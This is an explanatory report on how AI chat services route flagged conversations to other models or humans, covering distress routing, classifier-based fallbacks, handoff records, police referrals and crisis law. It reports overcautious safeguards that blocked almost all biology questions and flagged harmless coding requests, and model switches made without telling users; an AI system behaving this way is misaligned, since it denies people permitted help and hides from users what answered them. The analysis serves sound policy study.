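In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Its example was a conversation in which the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to talk out of them.

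Anthropic did the reverse when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers check each request, and a weaker model answers the ones they flag. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and according to Anthropic, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor).

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their handoffs differently because they were guarding against different dangers. A careless answer may harm a person in distress, so OpenAI looked for the model least likely to give one. An expert answer would help someone planning a cyberattack, so Anthropic looked for a model with less expertise. It would therefore be a mistake to send every conversation labeled "sensitive" to the same model, because the two cases call for opposite changes.

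OpenAI has since added a third arrangement for requests about cybersecurity and biology. When its GPT-5.6 models need extra time for a safety check, OpenAI tells the user about the delay and may offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user can also wait.

| | OpenAI, distress | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of acute distress | A classifier flags a restricted topic | A risky request, or many recent ones |
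| New model | At first a reasoning model, later GPT-5 Instant | Opus 4.8, later Opus 5 for biology | Luna, if the user chooses it |
| What moves | One message at a time | The rest of the conversation | The one request |
| What the user is told | The model's name, if they ask | A notice, and a label on the reply | A notice and a choice |
| False-alarm rate in the company's announcements | None | None | None |

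Both of the automatic designs changed within months. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending messages that showed distress to GPT-5 Instant, so that users would get help sooner. After that, the routing mainly moved people away from older models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to The Decoder, free users lost the distress routing along with the rest of the router. Routing for distress seems to have been a temporary measure until the default model improved.

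*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) introduced a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic later loosened its biology restrictions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, August 2026). It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and it rewrote the classifier's rules to let through everyday ones, such as how to read a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to a weaker model.

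### How often routing is wrong

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes both justified and mistaken switches, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or malware. A toxicologist might set off the classifier in nearly every session.

In Anthropic's tests, the August update reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. If all the requests it let through were harmless, roughly 85% or more of the earlier switches were false alarms, similar to the 82% for Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't say in the announcement how many the old or new classifier missed.

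Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This follows the logic of the threshold formula for dispatch. If missing a dangerous request could contribute to a biological weapon, even a very small probability of danger justifies switching models, especially when the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic describes an answer from Opus as a far better experience than a refusal.

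OpenAI's distress detector faces a harder base-rate problem because the messages it looks for are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 21 messages for every one it flagged correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations, but does not say how many. False positives mattered less after the October change, because a user switched by mistake got a model that was fast and, by OpenAI's account, good at such conversations.

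A classifier can also react to text the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A student who uploads a textbook chapter on toxins to get help with the bibliography could trigger a switch and not know why.

With GPT-5.6, a false alarm can affect later requests. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, the extra checks may apply for a time to everything it sends, and further risky activity extends that period. A security engineer whose legitimate work was flagged could then wait longer for help with something unrelated, such as a birthday invitation.

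A second check can reduce false alarms. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. Opus 5 switches to another model less often than Fable 5 does on cybersecurity requests. Looser rules may explain this as much as the second check does, because Opus 5 is less capable and Anthropic sets its safeguards to match its capability.

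### Whether it makes anyone safer

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models' responses fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often than before in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. It credits most of this improvement to a new version of GPT-5. For suicide and self-harm, it credits the new model and "additional safeguards". It also lists rerouting among its recent changes but gives no separate figure for it, so we can't tell from these results whether the router helped.

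Comparing models gives a better idea of what routing might have achieved. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

| Topic | Replies judged | Fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 507 | 42% |

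A user moved from GPT-4o to the new model at the right moment would presumably have benefited about this much. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. The comparison also leaves out users whose distress the router missed and any who stopped confiding in the assistant because its manner had suddenly changed.

Anthropic tested whether Fable 5's classifiers stop misuse. With the cybersecurity classifiers on, the model made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, and an outside tester found that it complied with none of the harmful single requests it received. However, Anthropic ran the hacking evaluation with flagged requests blocked outright, whereas the product passes them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The result supports the classifiers but doesn't show how much help an attacker could still get from Opus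 4.8.

### Switches that users discovered

OpenAI began testing its distress router in late September 2025 without telling users when it switched them to another model. According to The Decoder, users discovered that some messages were going to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Many of the complaints came from people who had chosen GPT-4o. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the strong reactions and said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

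That answer is only partly satisfactory, because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. The router also routes each message separately, so the question "which model are you?" might go back to the default model, which didn't write the reply that prompted it.

A similar dispute arose over Codex in February 2026. A paying user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, turned on its detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user posted the log on Hacker News in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out. That post also quotes OpenAI's plan to notify rerouted users throughout Codex and link to a page where they could verify their identity. The later GPT-5.6 checks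 come with a notice, and OpenAI promises that the retry option won't silently switch models.

These posts show that some users noticed and resented unannounced switches, but not how common this resentment was, because satisfied or unaware users had no reason to post. Still, the complaints resemble those of emergency callers who did not know what was happening on the other end of the line, and labeling the reply takes almost no effort.

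Anthropic's notices are a better example to follow, though they need careful wording in conversations about distress. Someone who has just written about wanting to die could read "your message was flagged" as an accusation. A plain label naming the model that answered, with an explanation for anyone who selects it, would be honest without interrupting the conversation.

### Who pays for a mistake

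A needless ambulance run mainly harms whoever needs that ambulance next. But when Fable 5's classifier wrongly triggers a handoff, it harms the user in that conversation, who gets a less capable model. This is serious for some people, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The mistake may also cost the user money. When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it still charges for the request if the category is biology, distillation or the development of advanced AI models, and it charges separately for the weaker model's answer. It justifies this by saying that these categories have the fewest false positives, so it must have measured its false-positive rates and could publish them.

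Dispatch systems limit the harm from false alarms partly by having several levels of response, while most safety routing has only two or three. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one of the more graded schemes. Opus 5.5 sends risky biology requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, and it blocks attempts to extract its private reasoning. Because the fallback model depends on the topic, a biologist whose request is flagged gets a more capable model than if every flagged request went to Opus 4.8.

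Routing decisions are also harder to reverse than dispatch decisions. In dispatch, a call-taker can override the protocol during the call, and a crew can correct the priority on arrival. Anthropic's users can select Fable 5 again, but the same classifier then checks the same conversation and may switch them back, so the company suggests editing the message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Neither option lets anyone correct the classifier's judgement, though security professionals and life-science organisations can apply for looser restrictions through Anthropic's verification programmes. OpenAI runs similar programmes and accepts complaints about mistaken checks, but a complaint about a single response doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account.

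Being slow to reverse a switch is defensible after suspected misuse, because an attacker would also claim that the switch was a mistake. It is much harder to defend after signs of distress. A novelist writing about a suicidal character poses no threat to anyone, and if the system wrongly accepts that explanation, the worst result is that the user gets the model they originally chose. OpenAI announced its distress router without mentioning any way to decline a switch. The system could let users return to their chosen model while keeping a record of the warning sign, so that the concern isn't lost when they switch back.

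### What the new model needs to know

A new model can continue sensibly only if it has a record of what has already happened. The simplest way to provide one is to send it the whole conversation. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that the company's system does this by running the same request again on the other model.

Some information still gets lost. If the first model has already begun to reply, the new one sees the unfinished text only when the application displays replies as they are written. Otherwise it starts the reply over. The first model's private reasoning may not carry over either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the example of Opus 5.5, which can't read the reasoning of Fable 5.1. Opus would see Fable's question about whether a headache began suddenly, but not the reasoning that identified bleeding around the brain as a possible cause. Developers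 are advised to keep the full history so that Fable can read its earlier reasoning if the conversation returns to it.

Actions are also easy to lose in a handoff. If a model requests a tool and the classifier then stops its reply partway through, Anthropic's rules require the developer to drop that request from the history. If the request was to alert a nurse, the new model would have no record of it, so the application should keep its own record of whether the alert went out.

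The assistant's record of urgency can make up for much of this if it also lists the advice already given, any question the user hasn't answered and any action under way. OpenAI's safety summaries are narrower, covering only facts relevant to a serious safety concern. The new model should receive the full conversation as well as the record, because it may need to check the user's own words. American dispatch centres take the same precaution by confirming a caller's location again after a transfer.

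The operator also has to decide when the conversation should return to the original model. Suppose a user says they have taken some tablets, is passed to a more careful model, and replies "twelve" when asked how many. That word alone doesn't suggest danger, so a router that judged each message separately could return the user to the default model during a possible overdose. OpenAI says its router takes the context of the conversation into account, which should make this less likely. Anthropic's apps avoid the problem by staying with the weaker model until the user changes it. For developers who set up automatic switching, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. When a user is in distress, the conversation should go back only when there is good reason to be less concerned, however long that takes.

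Finally, the new model has to be available. If Anthropic's fallback model is overloaded, the system doesn't attempt the switch and returns the original refusal, so the guide advises developers to reserve enough capacity. Developers who use Anthropic's models in their own products must also turn switching on. Until they do, a flagged request can produce a normal-looking response with no text, and an application that doesn't handle this case would show the user a blank reply.

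## What makes a handoff to a human work?

A person who takes over a conversation needs much the same record as a new model would. Unlike a model, the person may also arrive too late, make less effort than usual or misread a summary. The best evidence on these problems comes from customer service, where handoffs are common and a failure usually costs no more than a refund. In a crisis, the assistant may also not know where the user is, and there may be nobody on duty to take over.

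### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI system alongside their normal work, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The AI used a language model and handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats.

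Every AI chat had a human supervisor, who could follow it on a separate screen and take over at any time. Two monitoring programs also checked each chat, one for requests beyond the AI's abilities and the other for signs of frustration or doubt. Either program could trigger a takeover. A human took over in 65% of the AI chats the researchers analysed.

For the problems the AI could handle, supervised AI was about 15% faster than workers alone, but customers rated it 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. To find out how well the takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues paired each AI chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows the differences from those human-only chats.

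| What happened | AI chats | Duration | Customers who got in touch again within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after the monitor detected a technical limit | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Takeover after the monitor detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | 6.0 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Takeover started by the supervisor | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3.2 points fewer | 0.52 lower |
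| No takeover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The first two kinds of takeover took 21% and 50% longer, as the table shows. The paper's figures of 19.1% and 40.8% are unconverted coefficients from a model of the logarithm of duration. The 3.2-point fall in repeat contacts is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

After a technical takeover, customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout. After a takeover for frustration, they were much less satisfied and more likely to need help again. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to timing, because the frustration monitor usually triggered late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Judging by the paper's averages, customers had had about seven exchanges with the AI by then, compared with about three before a technical takeover. The researchers also suggest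 that the workers tried less hard because they saw these chats as lost causes.

The evidence for late timing is stronger than the evidence for reduced effort. Workers sent slightly fewer messages after a frustration takeover (8.9) than after a technical one (10.0). They also accounted for a smaller share of all the exchanges in the chat (43% against 65%), but nearly all of that gap arises because the AI had already been talking for longer. The best sign of reduced effort is that a language model rated workers as proactive in 44% of frustration takeovers and 58% of technical ones. Its empathy ratings were about the same for both, and its ratings largely agreed with those of human reviewers.

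A more serious limitation is that Alibaba randomised the workers but not the kinds of takeover. The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the type of problem, the customer's history and the tone of the first message. But a chat counts as a frustration takeover only if the customer became frustrated later, whereas the customer in the matched human-only chat may have stayed calm. Some customers would have become frustrated whoever handled the chat, so the handoff probably didn't cause all of the 0.93-point loss. Similarly, supervisors may have stepped into the chats that looked easiest to rescue.

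The ratings also don't establish that supervisors did better by stepping in early. Only about one customer in six left a rating, and if we treat the two estimates as independent, the 0.40-point gap between supervisor-led and frustration takeovers could be due to chance. The gap in repeat contacts, about 9 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance. Customers whose conversations no human took over were almost as dissatisfied as the frustrated ones, even though they were no more likely to make contact again. Much of the loss in ratings may therefore be because customers disliked dealing with this AI, which is now more than two years old.

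Even so, it makes sense to treat detected anger as a late sign that the assistant is failing and to look for earlier ones. In one chat that the paper reproduces, a customer said they had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI apologised, then replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer was still fairly calm, but the two amounts already showed that the answer was wrong. A worker then took over, confirmed the order number, found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest. A check for answers that contradict what the user has said could trigger a handoff like this before the user gets angry. A company could test whether earlier takeovers work better by randomly varying how readily its monitor triggers them.

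Unexpectedly, when the supervising workers handled chats on their own, customers rated them 0.09 points higher than the control group, and the workers switched to other chats slightly less often. Handing some routine work to the AI apparently let them concentrate. A company could instead employ specialists who only supervise AI, and they might step in sooner. But Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists would spend their days with frustrated customers and could lose touch with ordinary cases. The experiment did not include a specialised team, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

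### What the human needs to know

Hospitals have long regarded a change of shift as dangerous, because the next doctor or nurse may not learn something essential. Many use a fixed format for the handoff. SBAR, for example, covers the situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the actions still to take and what might go wrong, and ends with the recipient repeating the main points. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull et al., 2026) cites research that found fewer medical errors after hospitals introduced such formats.

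Designers of AI systems have proposed similar contents for a handoff note. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends passing on the full conversation, the user's original request, any partial results and the reason for the handoff. *Handoff Debt* (2026) includes an example note from one coding agent to another that adds what is still uncertain and a recommended next step. It also separates the facts the system recorded from the model's own account. An invented note to a nurse about a possible overdose shows how these parts fit together.

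| Part of the note | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the handoff | Possible overdose | Automatic check |
| Request | Wants to know whether to worry about tablets taken this evening | User |
| Reported facts | Took twelve painkillers; feels fine | User |
| Already done | Told the user to ring the poison line; no reply yet on whether they have | Conversation record |
| Unknown | Which painkiller, what strength, whether it was deliberate, where the user is | Not established |
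| Next step | Ask for the name on the packet and the user's location | Assistant's suggestion |

The source column lets the nurse see that "feels fine" is only what the user reported, and that nobody has ruled out a deliberate overdose. A free-form summary tends to blend such statements together. Bishop and colleagues tested an alternative on 13 unfinished tasks from a simulated work environment. Their system extracted facts from the computer's log and the outgoing worker's written report, flagged contradictions and recorded each fact's source before a language model wrote the handover. The system preserved about as much useful information as a language model that summarised the same material directly, and it introduced much less misinformation.

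This study is small, and nobody took over the tasks using the reports, so it measures the quality of the documents, not the success of the handoff. The workers' own reports also contained much advice on strategy that received no credit in the scoring. An assistant's record may similarly leave out details a person would have mentioned, such as that the user becomes defensive when asked about family.

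The order of a note can also matter. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to a firm restriction when one AI agent hands work to another. In 120 handoffs that passed the restriction on directly, a separate auditor model found no loss of information. When the handoff mentioned a plan or deadline before the restriction, the auditor found a loss in 28.3% of cases. Putting the restriction first prevented this in all 72 trials. A human reader may not make the same mistake, but a busy nurse is more likely to read the first line than the last, so the invented note starts with the possible overdose.

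The recipient of a good handoff note may still not read or understand it. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, looked at three commercial systems: Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce. All three pass on the conversation history or a summary, but their documentation doesn't describe any test of whether the recipient understands it. Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover" that would include such a test. They illustrate their approach with hypothetical cases and have not tried it on real staff.

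In urgent cases, the nurse could use a short version of the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver restates the handoff. The nurse could open by telling the user, "I understand you took twelve painkillers this evening. Which ones were they?" This shows the user that someone has read the conversation, and lets them correct the number. It also avoids making them start again, which annoyed some NHS 111 callers. The nurse should still ask open questions about the most dangerous points, for the same reason that MPDS forbids leading questions.

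The system also needs to record whether anyone accepted the case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a shared format that records escalations, handoffs and refusals to decide as separate events with stated reasons. A supervisor can then tell a deliberate refusal from a message that timed out. CHAP is still a draft, and its developers have not shown that it improves handoffs. But the principle is sound for safety cases, where the assistant should keep responsibility for the user until a named person accepts it.

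### How dispatch information affects police officers

A recipient can understand the message and still be misled by it. The clearest evidence comes from police work, where officers often arrive knowing only what a dispatcher told them.

In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) studied how a 911 call-taker's rating of risk affects how officers later see the incident. Callers reach a particular call-taker more or less by chance, and some of the 31 call-takers habitually gave higher ratings than their colleagues to the same kinds of call. Comparing calls across call-takers therefore gives an estimate of the effect of the rating itself. Simply comparing call-takers' ratings with officers' would not, because both groups should rate more dangerous incidents higher.

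The study covered more than 20,000 calls in southeast Michigan and focused on mental health and assaults outside the home. If the call-taker had rated a call high priority, officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to give it the same rating at the scene, according to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). This is a large effect, but some officers may have kept the original code because changing it was a nuisance. The council also notes that researchers still need to test whether high ratings lead officers to use more force.

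*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* provides more direct evidence on behaviour. In a randomised experiment, Paul Taylor tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. All heard that a strange man was walking around a house and looking in at the windows. Some then heard an update that he appeared to be holding a gun, others that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and a control group heard nothing more. On screen, the man suddenly pulled either a phone or a gun from his pocket.

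When the man was holding a phone, the dispatcher's update greatly affected how many officers shot him, according to Force Science News' *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

| Update from dispatch | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| None | 28% |
| Appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

Each row represents only about 50 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large. When the man pulled out a gun, every officer shot, although Taylor had the impression that officers expecting a phone shot much later. A wrong update could therefore endanger the officer as well as the man.

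These figures give an estimate of how reliable an update must be to protect an unarmed person. If the update is correct with probability *q*, the chance of a mistaken shooting in this scenario is 6*q* + 62(1 − *q*) percent. That is lower than the 28% without an update only if *q* is above about 61%. The threshold would differ outside the simulator, but an update that is only slightly better than a guess can do more harm than no update.

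Withholding all information about weapons would lose the benefit of accurate updates. Frayne and Clawson (2023), in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, defend routinely telling officers about weapons in advance. The article appears in the journal of Clawson's own organisation, but Taylor's results support part of its argument, since a correct update reduced mistaken shootings from 28% to 6%. However, officers cannot easily tell which updates are correct.

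A doubtful detail can become more alarming as it passes from person to person. Gillooly, who divides the call-taker's work into extracting, interpreting and classifying information, also analysed the 911 call that led police to arrest the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. at his own home in 2009. The caller was unsure what was happening, but the call-taker's handling of the call made the situation sound more threatening to the officer.

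An AI summary can introduce the same error at each of those stages. Suppose a user writes, "My brother has stopped answering me, and I know he used to keep a gun." A model might shorten this to "armed man, unresponsive", which gets both facts wrong. A safer summary would quote the user, mark as unconfirmed whether the brother still has the gun, and put any inferences on a separate line. It should also not treat missing information as reassuring, since a user who hasn't mentioned a weapon may still have one. A confidence label alone may not be enough, because Swedish dispatchers followed the AI's uncertain recommendations about as often as its confident ones.

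### Reaching someone in a crisis

A former dispatcher explains in Police1 why it is difficult for an assistant to call for help when a user writes that they don't want to be alive tomorrow. General chatbots cannot call or text 911. Even if they could, the chatbot service often has no reliable address for the user, so it may not know which of the many American emergency centres should get the call. The centre may also have no phone number to call back.

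Letting an assistant summon police also risks mistakes and abuse. The model could misread song lyrics or dark humour as a suicide note and send police to someone's home. Some people already engage in swatting, which means making false emergency reports to bring armed police to a victim's door, and the assistant would give them another way to do it. The operator therefore has to choose between less direct ways to involve another person.

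| Response | Who has to act next | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline number | The user | A working number for the user's country | The user may not call |
| Live transfer | A crisis counsellor | Someone free to answer, and the user's consent | The user may leave while waiting |
| Trusted contact | A friend or relative | The user having set it up earlier | The contact may miss the message or be part of the problem |
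| Review by company staff | A trained reviewer | Access to the conversation | It takes time, and may not put anyone in touch with the user |
| Referral to police | Police officers | A credible threat and a way to find the person | A false alarm can put the user in danger |

Only the live transfer is a full handoff, because the counsellor takes over the conversation. The other four can be useful, but the assistant should not act as if someone else were now looking after the user.

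Giving a hotline number is the easiest response, yet chatbots do it inconsistently. Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Moen (2026) collects similar results in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page on an app maker's website. In one published test, none of 29 mental-health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. In another, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Some of the tested models are old, but these failures concern a message that a company could write in advance.

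No published evidence appears to show how many users call a hotline after an assistant gives them the number. The nearest comparison is NHS 111, where many callers referred to emergency care did not go to an emergency department. Those callers had already phoned for help and spoken to someone, so chatbot users may be even less likely to act on a referral.

The threshold formula can take this into account. Let *e* be the share of real emergencies in which the response prevents the harm. Escalating is then worthwhile when

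*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eM*),

with *p*, *F* and *M* as in the earlier formula for over-triage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missed crisis is 1,000 times as bad as showing a number to someone who doesn't need it. If the number always worked, showing it would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%. If it helped only one person in 20, the threshold would rise to about 2%. That is still low, so the assistant should show the number readily. But 19 of every 20 people in real danger would still need something more.

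The assistant can make it easier for the user to call for help. The Police1 article suggests a one-tap button for a crisis line or 911, followed by help with what to say and short reminders during the call. It describes this as perhaps the most effective option because the user makes the call and the emergency service can work as usual. The suggestion is sensible, but the article doesn't test it.

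**Live transfer.** The same article proposes that the assistant offer to connect the user with a crisis counsellor, who would get a short summary of the conversation and decide whether to keep talking, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. A trained person, rather than an uncertain detector, would then decide whether to involve the police. The transfer would also take less effort from the user, who might accept an offered conversation but never dial a number.

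Whether a handoff works is likely to depend heavily on staffing, because waiting times rise steeply once counsellors are busy nearly all the time. The assistant should stay with the user until a counsellor answers, and offer another way to get help if nobody does. If it ends the chat after announcing the transfer, a long wait could leave the user with less support than before.

**Trusted contacts.** *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who disclosed her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. As her case shows, people close to a user may have no chance to help unless the assistant's operator has some way of reaching them. A single case can't establish how common such secrecy is, or whether a warning would have saved her.

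OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one way to involve a human. An adult user can nominate another adult as their contact, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notification. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.

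The notification says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in. Withholding details and the transcript protects the user's privacy, but it leaves out nearly everything a nurse would need from a handoff note, so the contact has to find out how serious the situation is. That may be acceptable for a friend, whose job is to call and ask. The delay is a bigger problem, since an hour is far too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. Such a user needs the emergency advice immediately, whatever happens with the review.

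The feature also requires the user to plan ahead, and people who hide their distress may be the least likely to do that. OpenAI has a similar system for teenagers whose parents have linked their accounts. Telling the user before any notification goes out is the right default for adults, though some may stop confiding in ChatGPT once they know that what they say could lead to a notification.

**Review by company staff.** Company reviewers also look at possible threats to other people. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems flag suspicious activity and trained staff assess it in context. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Their review resembles the second check that reduces false alarms in model routing, except that staff can read the surrounding conversation and consider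 whether the user is joking or writing a novel.

OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible because a dangerous user may not state the target, method and time of an attack. Gizmodo reports that when users want to hurt themselves, ChatGPT steers them towards real-world help. The distinction is reasonable, because the arrival of armed officers may harm someone at risk of suicide, while a potential victim of violence usually can't protect themselves without a warning.

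OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no baseline, so it's unclear from the number whether referrals are rising, what share of flagged conversations they represent, or how many threats were real. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

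Governments also ask companies for data in emergencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. These are separate from the referrals that the company starts itself, so the two figures shouldn't be combined.

Anthropic has made referrals too. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that this was one of two referrals within six weeks, the other involving an alleged threat against the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing the threshold for either decision. A company could say in general terms what kind of risk leads to a referral and who decides, without publishing details that would help people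 evade detection.

The threshold should be much higher for calling police than for showing a hotline number. Continuing the illustration, suppose that an unjustified police visit is 200 times as bad as an unneeded hotline number, and that a justified visit prevents the harm half the time. The formula then gives a threshold of about 29%.

The wording of a referral matters as much as the decision to make one, because a dispatcher may repeat it to officers on their way to the user's home. Staff should therefore pass on the exact words that caused concern, when the user wrote them, and what remains unconfirmed. They should also say how they obtained the address, since a billing address may be a parent's or a previous one.

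American law has begun to require chatbot operators to respond to crises, but mostly in the simplest way, by referring the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. An operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. Moen counts two state laws that require a crisis protocol.

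As enacted, SB 243 does not require a live transfer, a trusted contact or a report to police. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that lawmakers should go further and give chatbot companies a legal duty of care, instead of relying on voluntary commitments. A broad duty could lead companies to offer more effective help. It could also make them refer doubtful cases to protect themselves, as fear of blame led Oslo's dispatchers to do. Much would depend on whether the law also protected staff who reasonably decided not to call the police.

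From July 2027, operators covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued to users. They do not have to report how many of those users contacted the service or whether anyone answered.

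## How can one tell whether an escalation system works?

California will require operators to count their crisis referrals, but a count can't show whether the right users got them. To check that, an operator needs a reference standard for which conversations should be escalated, and has to apply it to both escalated and unescalated conversations. Few operators have published such a check. Most available results come from simulated crises scored by other AI models.

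### Choosing a reference standard

Dispatch researchers can usually find out what the ambulance crew saw. An assistant's operator has to choose between weaker kinds of evidence.

| Reference standard | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the transcript | Whether the assistant responded sensibly to what the user wrote | Whatever the user did not write, and what happened next |
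| Later outcome, such as a hospital admission | Whether the person came to harm | Harm that escalation prevented, and outcomes that never reach the operator |
| The user's own report | Whether the user understood the response and acted on it | People who don't reply, who may include those worst affected |

Experts who read the same text can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rating scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural background. Averaging such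 ratings would produce a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

Raters seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians filled in a 30-item form on each of 90 simulated conversations, with items such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Agreement reached 0.77, though all six clinicians worked for the same company and had trained on the form. They still disagreed 34% of the time about whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, the question closest to escalation. An operator should therefore write down what warrants escalation, have at least two people apply the rule separately, and publish how often they differ.

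Judging triage by outcomes avoids these disagreements but brings other problems. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* followed 12,653 patients with suspected COVID-19 and counted those who died or needed organ support within 30 days. Call-takers had sent an ambulance to 95% of the patients who died or needed organ support, and to 83% of the rest. Of the 2,000 patients who got no ambulance, 70 died or needed organ support. Some of these patients may have been only mildly ill when they called, so the dispute over whether to judge triage by risk or by outcome arises here too. With suicide, the opposite mistake is likely, because a user who accepts a transfer to a counsellor and is safe the next day looks like a false alarm if only the outcome is counted, even if the transfer was needed. Outcomes are therefore more useful for finding missed cases than for counting false alarms.

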